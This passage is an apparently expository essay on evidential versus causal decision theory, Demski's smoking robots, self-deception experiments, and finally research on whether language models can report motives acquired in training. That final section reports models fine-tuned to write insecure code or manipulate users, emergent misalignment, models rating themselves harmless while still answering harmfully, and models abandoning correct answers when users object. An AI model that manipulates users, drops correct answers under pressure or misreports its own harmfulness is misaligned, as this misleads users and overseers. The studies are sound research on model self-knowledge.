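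Choosing a policy at the moment of creation doesn't help, because the robot already has a utility function it cannot see. A commenter suggested, but later withdrew, the idea that the robots could all adopt a program that follows CDT and consults their true utility function. A robot that dislikes smoking does not know that it does, so it would worry that such a program might make it smoke. It would rather write "smoking is worth −1" into the program, and doing that would itself be evidence of its type.

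### Can CDT repair EDT?

Demski uses the robots to argue that CDT is for agents that cannot condition on every input to their decisions. If an agent could, its act would give it no further evidence about those inputs, and EDT and CDT would agree. Real agents often cannot, and an agent following EDT may then mistake the evidence an act provides for a reason to do it. CDT prevents this error by cutting the links that full knowledge of the inputs would have screened off. Demski thinks he got the idea from an academic paper, but he couldn't find it.

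The robots fit this claim well because their utility function is the only input hidden from them. If a robot that loves smoking could see its utility function, it would be certain of being destroyed whatever it did, so it would smoke. CDT leads it to smoke even without that knowledge.

Demski concedes that the robots are badly designed and that a better design might remove the problem without any need for CDT. He still considers them a fair extrapolation of existing AI systems and a fair model of one way people can be ignorant of their own values. Another commenter tried to find a case without an obvious design flaw. An agent can attempt a mission that has a 50 percent chance of success and is worth 100 if it succeeds and −1,000 if it fails. The agent can first run a calculation that reduces its payoff by 10 and will move the chance of success to either 1 or 99 percent. Running the calculation,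 and then going ahead only if the chance rises to 99 percent, is worth 0.5 × (0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000) − 10 = 34.5. Going ahead without it is worth −450.

The commenter argued that EDT would sometimes recommend skipping the calculation. If the agent always ran it, the agent would attempt missions only when the chance of success was 99 percent. An attempt would therefore be evidence of good odds, and attempting the mission at once would seem to be worth 89. But EDT conditions on everything the agent knows, including that it has not yet run the calculation, and an attempt made without that information is not evidence of good odds. The commenter accepted that the example had confused acting with calculating, but still thought it gave a rough idea of how badly designed an agent must be before the theories give different recommendations.

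Any machine is subject to some hidden influences, such as a cosmic ray flipping a bit in the middle of a calculation. A machine that finds itself about to do something bizarre should conclude that it is probably malfunctioning and shut down. CDT doesn't help here, because cutting the link between the act and the fault could prevent the machine from drawing that conclusion. Demski made this point himself in October 2017, in a sequel he wrote after a reply to the robots case had nearly persuaded him to give up on CDT.

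### Robots with reversed payoffs

Johannes Treutlein replied with a version of the case in which the robots no longer care about survival. A lover gains 10 from smoking but then loses 100 by falling ill, unless the hunter destroys it first. Smoking is therefore worth +10 to a lover that the hunter will destroy and −90 to one that will survive. The other robots value smoking at −100 whether or not the hunter destroys them, and refraining is worth 0 to every robot. As before, the hunter destroys all the lovers and no other robots.

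A lover should smoke, since it will not live to be ill. But if half the robots are lovers, its score for smoking under CDT is

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40

so it refrains. Under EDT, it reasons that robots of the other type never have a reason to smoke. If it smokes, it is almost certainly a lover, the hunter will destroy it, and smoking is worth about +10. So it smokes, and it is right to.

The figure of +10 depends on lovers already smoking habitually. If robots of both types smoked only by accident, at the same rate, half of all smokers would be lovers, and EDT would also score smoking at −40. EDT would recommend smoking only if lovers smoked more than nine times as often as the others. EDT can therefore get this case right, but a population of robots could also get stuck with every lover refraining.

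CDT does not give the robot this chance. It makes two changes to the EDT calculation: it stops the robot from treating its act as a way of changing its type, and it stops the robot from learning about its type from the act. In Demski's original case the second change did no harm, because smoking was better by 10 for a lover at any credence. With the reversed payoffs, the right act depends on the robot's type, much as in the Psychopath Button. Joyce would have the agent there learn from its own inclinations before choosing, but these robots cannot observe their inclinations.

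### The magic sword

Another commenter thought CDT was right to recommend refraining, and retold the case to show why. A kingdom contains good people and evil people, and nobody is sure which they are. A magic sword guides good people to heroic deeds but makes evil people itch terribly for the rest of their lives. By a good person's values, taking the sword is worth +10 if the taker is good and −90 if the taker is evil. By an evil person's values, those outcomes are worth 0 and −100. Leaving the sword is worth 0. These are Treutlein's payoffs except for one entry, which the commenter thought Treutlein had got wrong.

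A good woman who thinks that half the kingdom is evil should surely leave the sword alone, as CDT recommends. She should take it only if she is more than 90 percent confident that she is good. A real person might infer that she is good from a warm feeling at the thought of doing heroic deeds, but the commenter points out that the robots lack this extra evidence. If people could learn about their own motives only from their final decisions, and had made no revealing decisions before, refusing the sword would seem sensible.

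The story is persuasive partly because we imagine advising the woman, and we don't know whether she is good either. Her decision module, however, already contains a good person's values. If every good person followed EDT and was used to taking swords, all of them would become heroes and evil people would leave the swords alone, so nobody would itch. Under CDT, with the kingdom evenly divided between good and evil people, everybody would leave the swords alone. The woman who takes the sword on EDT's advice has not fooled herself about her character, because people with evil values would not have made her choice.

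A follower of CDT also accepts strange bets in Demski's original case. Suppose all lovers smoke and no other robots do. A lover about to smoke still uses its starting credence of 0.5 in survival. It would therefore pay 0.4 for a ticket that comes with the cigarette and pays 1 if the robot survives, although it knows that robots that choose to smoke never survive. *Dutch-Booking CDT* argues more generally that if an agent follows CDT and its causal expectations differ from the conditional expectations that EDT uses, someone can offer it a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. The post does not establish exactly which decision problems allow this, but the ticket example shows that CDT can value a bet wrongly even where it recommends the right act.

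### Two states of knowledge in one formula

Treutlein does not think either case shows that one theory is better. In his view, the robots' calculations contain a mistake that has nothing to do with causation. When a lover works out what would happen if it were not a lover, it uses the probability of being another type of robot but still values the outcome as a lover would. The probability comes from a module that has no access to the robot's type, while the utility comes from a module that has the type built in. Under EDT, the robot can therefore get what Treutlein calls "back-handed" information about its own utility function.

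He proposes that a robot unsure of its utility function should value each possibility as it would if that possibility were true:

V(A) = P(lover | A) × (value of A to a lover) + P(other | A) × (value of A to another robot)

In the original case, lovers are always destroyed and the others always survive, so this becomes:

V(smoke) = P(lover | smoke) × (−90) + P(other | smoke) × (−1)

V(refrain) = P(lover | refrain) × (−100)

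Every robot now gets the same scores, whatever its type, so apart from accidents they all do the same thing. Smoking is no longer evidence of a robot's type, so P(lover | smoke) and P(lover | refrain) both equal n. With n = 0.5, smoking scores −45.5 and refraining scores −50, so all the robots smoke. CDT gives the same scores if it uses the same values. With the reversed payoffs, smoking scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−100) = −45, so every robot refrains under both theories.

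With the repaired formula, EDT and CDT no longer disagree, but some robots do worse. In the original case, robots that dislike smoking now smoke, and each loses 1. In the reversed case, lovers miss a gain of 10. The formula makes the two theories agree by ignoring the one part of the robot that has the right information. It also adds a lover's utilities to those of another robot, which makes sense only if they can be compared on a common scale.

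The original formula was also probably not a mistake. The robots choose the act that is best by their actual beliefs and desires, and an agent can do that without knowing what those beliefs and desires are. *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* notes that Ahmed cannot easily require such knowledge, because in his own book he treats beliefs and desires as a "complicated amalgam of preferences" that a theorist derives from an agent's preferences between options. The axioms behind that derivation do not imply that the agent knows the result. So an evidentialist who takes this view of belief and desire cannot dismiss the robots as incoherent. But a causal theorist who accepts the mixed formula must also accept the case with reversed payoffs, in which CDT fails. On either reading of the formula, the robots do not give CDT a general advantage over EDT.

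### Keeping the evidence

To use what an act reveals without treating the act as a way to change what it reveals, Demski first suggested choosing the act with the greater "gain". To calculate the gain of an act A, the agent updates on the supposition that it does A, then works out how much better A is than the other act given that information. In the original case, smoking has a gain of +10 for a lover and refraining has −10, so the lover smokes.

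Demski thought the rule would also work for the reversed payoffs, but Treutlein found an error. If a lover refrains, its gain is

90 − 100 × P(lover | refrain)

With equal numbers of each type, P(lover | refrain) is at most about 0.5, so the gain from refraining is at least 40, while the gain from smoking is 10. The lover therefore refrains, as it does under CDT. Treutlein also noticed that the rule resembles Wedgwood's benchmark theory. When there are two acts, the gain is exactly twice the benchmark score.

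Demski's sequel considers a more ordinary kind of self-ignorance. A football fan always forgets which of four teams she supports, but when she buys a mug on impulse, she picks the right one 95 percent of the time. The right mug is worth 10 to her and a wrong one −10. CDT doesn't treat her choice as evidence about her favourite team, because the team is a hidden cause of the choice. Each mug therefore has a one-in-four chance of being right and scores −5, so she buys nothing. EDT does treat the choice as evidence, so buying a mug scores 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9.

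EDT seems clearly right this time. Demski concluded that EDT confuses evidence with influence, while CDT discards both. His new rule was that an agent should first update on having chosen an act, then check that no other act would have better effects. He later recognised this as Skyrms's strict form of the ratifiability test.

In the original robots case, the test works. Whichever act a lover supposes it has chosen, smoking is better by 10, so only smoking passes, while for the other robots only refraining passes. With the reversed payoffs, both acts pass for a lover. Smoking passes because a lover that has chosen to smoke expects to be destroyed and prefers +10 to 0. Refraining passes because a lover that has chosen to refrain thinks it may well survive, which makes smoking look too dangerous. The test likewise permits the football fan to buy any of the mugs, or none.

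The test therefore permits the right act in each case but does not always require it. Picking the ratifiable act with the highest expected value would bring back the mistake that CDT was meant to remove. Suppose that lovers in the reversed case also hate being lovers, which lowers their utility by 1,000. A lover that chooses to smoke is sure that it is a lover, and expects 10 − 1,000 = −990. If lovers generally refrain, a lover that refrains gives itself only an even chance of being a lover, and expects −500. Refraining has the higher expected value only because it keeps the robot ignorant of a fact it would dislike. Demski considered using CDT to choose among the acts that pass the test, but CDT needs a starting credence, and he found no good general way to set one because the appropriate credence depends on which act the robot will choose.

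In a 1988 paper, Armendt argued that CDT needs no such supplement because it makes no bad recommendations in the examples critics had offered. The football fan is a harder example for that view. She can think that CDT wastes information without preferring good news to good results.

### Knowing one's policy

At the end of October 2017, Demski proposed a stronger version of the tickle defence. Suppose an agent follows EDT but occasionally acts at random, and it knows in advance which policy it will follow. The random acts give every option some probability, so EDT scores are defined for all of them. Since the agent already knows its policy, it can learn only the outcome of the randomization from its act. If that outcome is unrelated to the hidden trait, the act is no evidence of the trait, and EDT recommends the same acts as CDT.

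This applies well beyond the robots. The agent would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem if the predictor could foresee its policy but not its random acts. It would also refuse to cooperate with a copy of itself in a Prisoner's Dilemma if the copy used a different random device. The theories still disagree when someone, such as a perfect predictor, can predict even the random acts. For such cases, Demski suggested changing CDT instead, so that the agent treats an event as an effect of its act if learning of the event would change the probability it gives to that act. The modified CDT recommends taking one box when the predictor is perfect.

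A reader asked what this rule implies about the consistency of the logic an agent reasons with. An agent's act can be evidence about whether that logic is consistent, but it is absurd to think the act could make it consistent. Demski agreed that his rule seemed to get this wrong and described the whole structure as "far from watertight".

Eells required the agent to know what it wants, whereas this defence requires it to know what it will choose. In the original robots case, however, a robot that learned that its policy was to smoke could conclude that it was a lover. It would then smoke under either theory, since it would expect destruction whatever it did. The defence therefore succeeds by giving the robot information that Demski's design withheld. With the reversed payoffs, a robot can know its policy and still learn nothing about its preferences. If all the robots refrain, a lover that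 knows it will refrain still has only a 0.5 credence that it is a lover. EDT and CDT then both score smoking at −40, and both are wrong about what would be best for the lover.

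## Experiments on people whose choices inform them about themselves

Demski's robots can learn what they like only from what they do. People can also notice a craving or ask themselves what they want, and Eells's defence of EDT requires them to do this well. Psychologists have tested how well they do it, and whether they choose some acts because of what those acts would indicate about them. At a colloquium covered by Stanford University News Service, the philosopher Kent Bach gave an everyday example of such a choice. Researchers had found more heart disease among balding men, and male hormones might explain both. Bach suggested that some men who had never minded being bald might now start treating it, which would remove a sign of heart disease without changing its cause.

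### The cold-water experiment

Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, created a medical Newcomb problem in the laboratory. PsyBlog's *Self-Deception In Psychology* (2023) reports that they recruited 38 undergraduates, supposedly for research on the "psychological and medical aspects of athletics". Each student held a forearm in circulating cold water until the pain became intolerable. The experimenters then told the students that some people are born with a heart condition that makes life shorter and less pleasant. They told one group that a healthy heart increases tolerance for cold after exercise, and the other group that it reduces it. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, add that the students saw charts of lifespans for the two types of heart. Each student then rode an exercise bike for a minute and repeated the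 cold-water test.

The story about hearts was false, but for anyone who believed it, heart type was a hidden trait fixed at birth. Keeping an arm in the water longer could not improve it. Most students still changed their tolerance in the direction they thought indicated a healthy heart. A wish to look tough might explain why one group held on longer, but not why the other gave up sooner.

When asked, most of the students denied having tried to change their tolerance. The minority who admitted trying were less confident in the diagnosis, and Mijović-Prelec and Prelec describe them as pessimistic about their hearts. Tversky thought such denial was "an essential step" towards concluding that one was healthy.

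The admitters behaved roughly as Eells would expect. They knew which desire had caused the change, so they could infer little about their hearts from it. The deniers are a problem for him, because the tickle defence assumes that an agent fully knows her beliefs and desires, and many of these students apparently did not know that they were trying to get a good result. The evidence is limited because the students answered after the test, while the defence requires that they know their motive beforehand. Some may also have admitted trying because they were already pessimistic about their hearts.

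Quattrone and Tversky thought that many deniers unconsciously believed they had tried to shift. Mele (1998), in *Real Self-Deception*, argues that the results don't require this belief. He imagines Ann, who goes to law school because she wants her parents' love but thinks she is going only because she wants to be a lawyer. Her desire can move her without her believing, at any level, that it does. Similarly, a student may want good news, know what would count as good, and hold on longer without believing that she is trying to. Most people think they cannot control their pain threshold, which makes it easier to deny having tried.

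Mijović-Prelec and Prelec reply that whatever shifted the students' tolerance had to register both the natural level and the altered one. The dispute matters for Huttegger's claim that deliberation can make an act uninformative. If the deniers had a hidden belief about their motive, more reflection might have uncovered it. If Mele is right, they may have had no such belief, and would have had to infer their motive from their behaviour, as an observer would.

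### Voting for the sake of other people's votes

In their second experiment, Quattrone and Tversky gave each of 315 undergraduates one of two theories about which voters determine the margin of victory in an election. Under one theory, a student could imagine that her own vote would bring out other people who thought as she did. Under the other, her vote would not be a sign of how the election would go. Her vote had the same causal effect under both theories, but students who read the first were more likely to say they would vote.

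Suppose a student loses 1 unit of utility by voting and gains 1,000 if her side wins. Under EDT, she should vote if doing so raises her credence in victory by more than 0.001. If she thinks that people like her will probably all vote or all stay at home, voting could easily raise her credence by 0.05, which is worth 50 units to her. Under CDT, she counts only the tiny chance that her vote will change the result.

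The voting result, unlike the cold-water result, also fits functional decision theory (FDT). FDT may recommend voting if like-minded voters reason as the student does, but it does not support holding an arm in cold water for longer, because a heart does not reason. The voting study is also weaker evidence because the students only stated an intention, and some may have believed that their votes would cause others to vote, in which case they were reasoning causally from a false premise. The study bears on the same assumption about self-knowledge as the cold-water experiment, because a student who already knew how strongly people with her views were inclined to vote would learn little about them from her own vote.

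### Self-signalling

In 1995, Ronit Bodner and Drazen Prelec proposed a model of people who act partly to get good news about themselves. It applies to a trait that matters to the person, that she cannot observe by introspection, and that her acts might reveal. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec give the value of an act x to a person whose actual trait is t* as:

V(x, t*) = u(x, t*) + λ × Σ v(t) × P(t | x)

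Here u is the act's ordinary value, called outcome utility in the model. The second term is the act's diagnostic utility, where v(t) is how good or bad it would feel to discover that she has trait t, P(t | x) is her credence in t after doing x, and λ is the weight she gives to such news. Although she cannot observe her actual trait, it affects her choice through u, much as a robot's decision module uses a utility function that its epistemic module cannot access.

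The model still needs a rule for what she infers from her act, and there are two options. Under the first, she takes the act at face value and assumes that she chose it only for ordinary reasons. Under the second, she discounts the act as evidence because she knows that she also chose it for what it would tell her about herself.

A numerical example illustrates the difference. Thirty percent of women have a lesion that makes smoking worth +5 to them. Smoking is worth −1 to the others, and refraining is worth 0 to everyone. No woman can tell which group she is in. Learning that she has the lesion would be worth −20 to her, and λ is 1. The example concerns a woman who has the lesion.

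| How she interprets her acts | P(lesion) if she refrains | Value of refraining | Value of smoking |
|---|---|---|---|
| At face value | 0 | 0 | −15 |
| With discounting | 0.3 | −6 | −15 |

If she takes her acts at face value, she thinks that women smoke only if they enjoy it. She refrains and wrongly concludes that she is healthy. If she discounts, she realizes that a woman with the lesion would refrain too, so refraining leaves her credence at 0.3. She still refrains, because smoking would suggest that she has the lesion. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec compare her to a student who keeps announcing that she will finish her dissertation on time. The student may not believe her announcement, but she would believe the opposite if she said it.

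This is a problem for the tickle defence. If a woman knows why she refrains from smoking, refraining gives her no good news, but smoking would still be bad news. For neither act to be evidence, she would also have to know whether she enjoys smoking. Knowing one of her motives is therefore not enough, and Eells was right to assume that the agent knows all her beliefs and desires. Tversky and Quattrone described the same asymmetry in 1985 when they compared Calvinists with Catholics. Calvinists believed that God had already chosen whom to save, so good works could not earn salvation. But a single sin could be proof of damnation, whereas a Catholic could make up for a sin or confess it.

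Mijović-Prelec and Prelec also tested the model with money at stake. They showed 85 Princeton students 100 Korean characters and asked whether each looked more male or more female. An answer was correct, and earned two cents, if it matched the majority opinion of an earlier group. The students then saw the same characters in a new order. Before each one appeared, they had to guess which sex it would look like, and after seeing it they classified it again. Each correct guess and each correct classification earned two cents. One group also competed for a $40 bonus for accurate classifications, and the other for a $40 bonus for accurate guesses.

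If a student had guessed "male" and then saw a female-looking character, calling it male could not improve her guess and would probably lose her two cents. But it would let her go on feeling that she might win the bonus for guesses. The published shares of each pattern of answers imply the following rates.

| | Bonus for classifications | Bonus for guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the original classification when it contradicted the guess | 40% | 49% |
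| Changed the original classification when it agreed with the guess | 22% | 16% |

The second row measures ordinary inconsistency. In both groups, students changed their classifications far more often when the change made a guess look right, and the difference was larger when guesses could earn the bonus. Closer attention to the characters among students with a bonus for classifications does not seem to explain this, because it should also have made them more consistent when their guess agreed with their original answer, and they were less consistent. The students' confidence was highest at moderate levels of self-deception, which fits the idea that those who deceived themselves most no longer believed their own answers.

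The model also fits some consumer choices. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec describe unpublished work from 2007 in which people would pay relatively more for a healthy food when the alternatives included unhealthy ones. Choosing an apple suggests self-control if the alternative is a cookie, but not if it is organic pasta.

### Interventions and symptoms

Other experiments suggest that people often reason as causal theorists recommend. Sloman and Hagmayer (2006) proposed in *The causal psycho-logic of choice* that people think of a deliberate choice as an intervention, like setting a variable with Pearl's do-operator, and so don't treat it as evidence of its usual causes. Hagmayer and Sloman supported this with four experiments in *Decision makers conceive of their choices as interventions*. In two, participants based their choices on the causal structure of a story rather than the statistical relation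 between acts and outcomes. In the other two, participants treated choices and interventions similarly.

If people generally think this way, it is puzzling that the cold-water students changed their tolerance. Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, suggest that people can regard the same behaviour either as something they did or as something they observed about themselves, and choose whichever view flatters them, provided that the facts are vague enough. They tested this with a dot-tracking task and found self-deception only when the feedback was vague. Tolerance of cold water is vague because nobody knows exactly when pain becomes intolerable. Lighting a cigarette is more clearly an action, so it is harder for smokers to regard it as something they merely observed.

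In *Effort denial in self-deception*, Fernbach, Hagmayer and Sloman (2014) propose that people divide their belief between two explanations of an act, that they chose it freely or that something outside their control produced it, and shift belief from one to the other when it suits them. In the first experiment, women changed their tolerance for pain when they believed it indicated how good their skin would be in future, but their reports of how hard they had tried implied the opposite. In the second, people did the same in a search for hidden pictures that supposedly measured self-control.

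The smoker who was unsure whether the population statistics applied to her divided her credence in a similar way, and EDT's advice depended on how she divided it. The 2014 experiments suggest that people may shift such credences to suit the conclusion they want. The tickle defence requires an agent to believe that the trait affects her only through desires she knows about, and this belief gives the defence little support if she adopts it because it is comforting.

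The 2014 pain experiment is the closest to a replication of the cold-water study. In *Self-deception Beyond Speculation*, Moldoveanu and Visu-Petra (2025) describe research on motives for self-deception as limited and note that later researchers did not pursue the early methods very far. In a newer method, researchers give some people a test with the answers attached, then ask them to predict their score on another test without answers. These people typically predict higher scores than people who never had answers.

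*Acting Immorally to Self-Enhance* (Dommer, 2025) reports four studies of people who could cheat for no reward except feeling better about themselves. Penn State's *Fool yourself* gives the details. In one, 195 people took an intelligence test, and those who saw the correct answers highlighted reported higher scores than the rest and overestimated how well they would do on a second test without highlighting. In another, people who could see the solutions to word puzzles claimed to have solved more of them, gave their intelligence more of the credit, and were more inclined to call the puzzles a good test of intelligence. In a calorie-counting study, 288 students tended to enter lower figures when they had to estimate. This result is less convincing because the low figures could have been honest errors.

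These participants could see the answers on the screen but didn't take this into account when they judged their own ability. The result bears more on whether people use what they know, as Joyce's principle of Full Information requires, than on whether they can know what produced their behaviour. Dommer also found that people cheated less on a test of financial literacy after reading that most American adults would fail one. She thinks doubt about their abilities may have made them care more about an accurate result.

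### What people can say about their reasons

The best-known evidence against introspection comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one study, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When the experimenters asked why, nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices with a plausible theory that an observer might also offer, rather than by looking inward.

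Critics thought this went too far. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller argued in 1978 that psychologists should ask when, rather than whether, people can report on their mental processes. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can report fairly accurately on what they are attending to at the moment, and that many errors arise when experimenters ask them later to explain themselves. Ben Newell and David Shanks pointed out in 2014 that the position of the stockings may have affected the shoppers' choices only indirectly. If the shoppers looked from left to right and tended to favour the pair they had just seen, they could have known which pair they preferred without knowing that the order had influenced them.

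This last criticism helps Eells. The smoker needs to know only that she has a craving, not why she has it. Likewise, a shopper who knew that she preferred the last pair knew the desire behind her choice, even if she was wrong about its source. The stocking experiment is more of a problem for the assumption that a hidden influence doesn't change the agent's decision rule. If all four pairs seemed equally good and position determined which one a shopper settled on, then position affected how she chose, not what she wanted. In the smoking example, even a small effect of that kind made EDT favour refraining.

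None of these experiments measures how often people are right about their desires before they act, so we cannot infer from them whether anyone reaches the 98 percent accuracy the smoker needed. But they make it hard to assume such accuracy when a person wants a particular answer. A craving for nicotine is relatively easy to recognise by introspection, whereas a person who fears she is selfish or ill has a reason to misread her motives.

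### Why the results do not settle what is rational

EDT requires an agent to use all her evidence, so students who change their tolerance to get good news may not be following it, even though they seem to be. A student who knew she was holding on longer only to get a good result would learn nothing about her heart from it, and would have no reason under EDT to bear the extra pain. The deniers felt reassured because they had misjudged their own motives. Both evidentialists and causal theorists can call this a mistake.

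CDT sometimes allows self-signalling. Holding on for longer causes relief, at least in someone who takes her acts at face value. If she values the relief more than she minds the pain, CDT also recommends holding on. To separate the two motives, an experimenter could tell students that they would forget the test immediately afterwards. A student who wanted relief would then have little reason to change her tolerance, but a follower of EDT who thought the change was evidence of a healthy heart would have as much reason as before.

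*A Response to Prelec* considers someone who has quit smoking and is tempted by a single cigarette. The cigarette would be pleasant, but smoking it would be bad news about her. Many people would advise her not to smoke it. This advice doesn't clearly favor EDT, because a causal theorist can give it too. One cigarette can cause others by reviving the habit or weakening her confidence that she can resist.

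The philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, who organized the Stanford colloquium, denied that the cold-water students were deceiving themselves. He thought seeking evidence of one's salvation or health could be as rational as planning for future benefits, especially for people who cannot know the causes of future events. But most of the students denied having sought such evidence. If this was a reasonable way to choose, it is odd that it worked best for those who did not know they were doing it.

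Hagmayer and Sloman's results do not vindicate CDT either. People may treat their choices as interventions even when a hidden trait has influenced those choices, and so ignore real evidence. In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern adds that even if an agent is right to treat her option as an intervention, it may not be independent of everything it cannot affect. She may have what Stern calls "exotic evidence", which is evidence about something causally downstream. In Price's crystal ball example, she can be sure that nothing made her choose heads and still have to decide whether to bet against what the ball shows.

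## What language models can report about motives they acquired in training

Quattrone and Tversky could only infer why their students held on longer, but researchers can train a particular tendency into a language model and then ask the model about it. A language model is a program that writes text one word, or part of a word, at a time. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, which developers set by training it on a vast amount of text. They can change its behaviour later by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. The model processes text in a series of stages called layers, and the temporary values it computes at each layer are its activations. A training-induced motive is a goal or tendency that a model acquired in training, whether or not its developers intended it.

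Suppose fine-tuning has made a model prefer risky bets, and the model correctly says that it likes risk. The model may be repeating a fact about itself that fine-tuning stored along with the preference. It may have inferred the preference from bets it made earlier in the conversation, as an outside observer could. Or its answer may depend on the internal state that is about to produce its next bet. Only access to that state could serve as a tickle, which an agent has to notice before choosing. A stored fact may be true of the model in general but wrong about the current choice, and past bets reveal a motive only after the model has acted on it.

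### Describing a trained tendency

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour without describing it, and found that the models could often describe it themselves. For example, as *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) recounts, a model trained on insecure code could state "The code I write is insecure".

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of these experiments on open models, whose parameters anyone can download. They trained one model to prefer a 50 percent chance of a large reward to a smaller certain one, another to write insecure code, and others to manipulate a person into saying a target word, either "ring" or "spring". They then asked questions such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" and asked which word the model wanted the user to say.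 The answers showed awareness of the trained tendency 100 percent of the time for risk, 82 percent for code, and 72 and 68 percent for the two words.

Bozoukov and colleagues got similar results by adding a single fixed pattern to the model's activations. When they added the pattern for risk and asked about code, or the reverse, only 10 to 22 percent of answers counted as self-aware, so the patterns did not simply produce self-aware answers to any question.

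Training that pushes a model towards risky bets might also push it towards the word "risk" when asked for a one-word answer. The model would then give a true report without having detected its preference. Adam Morris and Dillon Plunkett call this "causal bypassing" in a 2025 post, *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. They quote Betley and colleagues, who could not tell whether their models' reports came from introspection or from "a common cause (two different effects of the same training data)". If training produces the report and the choice separately, the report is still evidence about the motive. But it need not screen off the choice from the motive, because the choice may reveal something about the motive that the report does not.

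In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) changed a motive and then partly reversed the change. They fine-tuned three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 samples of insecure code. Such training can make a model harmful in many unrelated ways. They then fine-tuned the same models on correct answers or secure code. At each stage, they measured how harmful the models' answers were and asked the models to rate themselves, for instance as good or evil.

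| Average score, from 0 to 1 | Measured harmfulness | Self-rating |
|---|---|---|
| After wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| After correct trivia answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| After insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| After secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Across all 15 models, including the three originals, the rank correlation between harmfulness and self-rating was 0.79, so the self-ratings clearly contain information about harmfulness. But after the corrective trivia training, the models described themselves as nearly harmless even though the two smaller ones still gave harmful answers. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, since Vaugrante and colleagues counted only the worst of ten answers to each harmful prompt. Still, if the self-ratings depended on whatever produced the harmful answers, it is surprising that they fell so much further than the harmfulness scores. Training may have changed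 how the models describe themselves more than it changed what they do.

### Preferences with known weights

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, to choose on behalf of 100 characters with randomly generated preferences. They made the preferences random because a model could guess whether it likes risk but could hardly guess a set of random numbers. Macbeth, for example, was choosing between condos with five attributes, such as ceiling height, and gave each attribute a weight between −100 and 100. The models saw 50 of each character's choices but never the weights.

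Plunkett and colleagues used each model's new choices to estimate the weight it gave each attribute. In separate conversations, they asked the model to imagine making such a choice and report its weights. The model could not see its earlier choices, so it could not infer its preferences from them. The correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The original models' answers to the same questions had correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01 with the trained models' weights, so common sense does not explain the result.

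The researchers then trained the models on accurate reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also raised the correlations for preferences the researchers had not instilled, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. By comparison, the highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

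These results are impressive but fall well short of the self-knowledge that the tickle defence needs. If the reported and actual weights both followed a bell curve centred on zero, a correlation of 0.54 would mean that the model correctly reported whether an attribute counted for or against an option about 68 percent of the time. A correlation of 0.75 would raise this to 77 percent. The smoker needed to be right about her craving roughly 98 percent of the time. Plunkett and colleagues also leave open whether the models introspected at all, since fine-tuning them to make the choices might, as a side effect, have taught them to give accurate reports.

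Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for evidence on this point within the models. They repeated the experiment on the open Qwen3 models and tested the largest, with 32 billion parameters, at different points in its training. Early on, its choices already correlated with the intended preferences at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only about 0.25. Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although the training had never included any reports. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to choose about as well but not to report accurately, and in two of them the reports correlated negatively with the choices.

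For part of its training, the large model was much like Demski's robots in that it chose by preferences it could not report. Atkinson and colleagues found that as training continued, these preferences moved five or six layers closer to the network's input. They suggest that a model can report a preference only if it appears early enough in the network for the model's existing mechanisms for verbalizing to use it. In support of this, a 14-billion-parameter model gave better reports when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers.

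They also compared 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair had learned to choose well for the same character, but only one gave accurate reports. For each model, the researchers scored how much each trained component contributed to the choices and to the reports. The average similarity between the two patterns was 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones, where 1 is an exact match. They then switched off all but the components that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. The inaccurate models needed 8 to 12 times as many components as the accurate ones to recover the same share of the training's effect.

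This is the best evidence so far that a model's report can come from the same source as its choice. But it concerns simple preferences that a model adopts on behalf of a fictional character, and the similarity scores overlap too much to certify any single model. Atkinson and colleagues add that an accurate model with a low similarity score might be "a correct confabulator", right about its preferences for some unrelated reason. Even when a report and a choice share components, the model may not consult the report, or anything like it, when it chooses.

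### Tendencies that nobody planned

Researchers usually instil one clear tendency at a time, whereas ordinary training produces many tendencies that nobody wrote down. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether models can predict such tendencies in themselves. They ran nine sets of behavioural tests on twelve models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, counting versions with and without written reasoning separately. One set measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, in each of many school and university subjects. The model then had to predict its own rate for each subject. Llama 3.3 70B predicted a rate of zero for every subject.

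As a control, Blandfort and Pawar asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". The table gives the average correlation between the predictions and the model's behaviour.

| What the model saw | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 |

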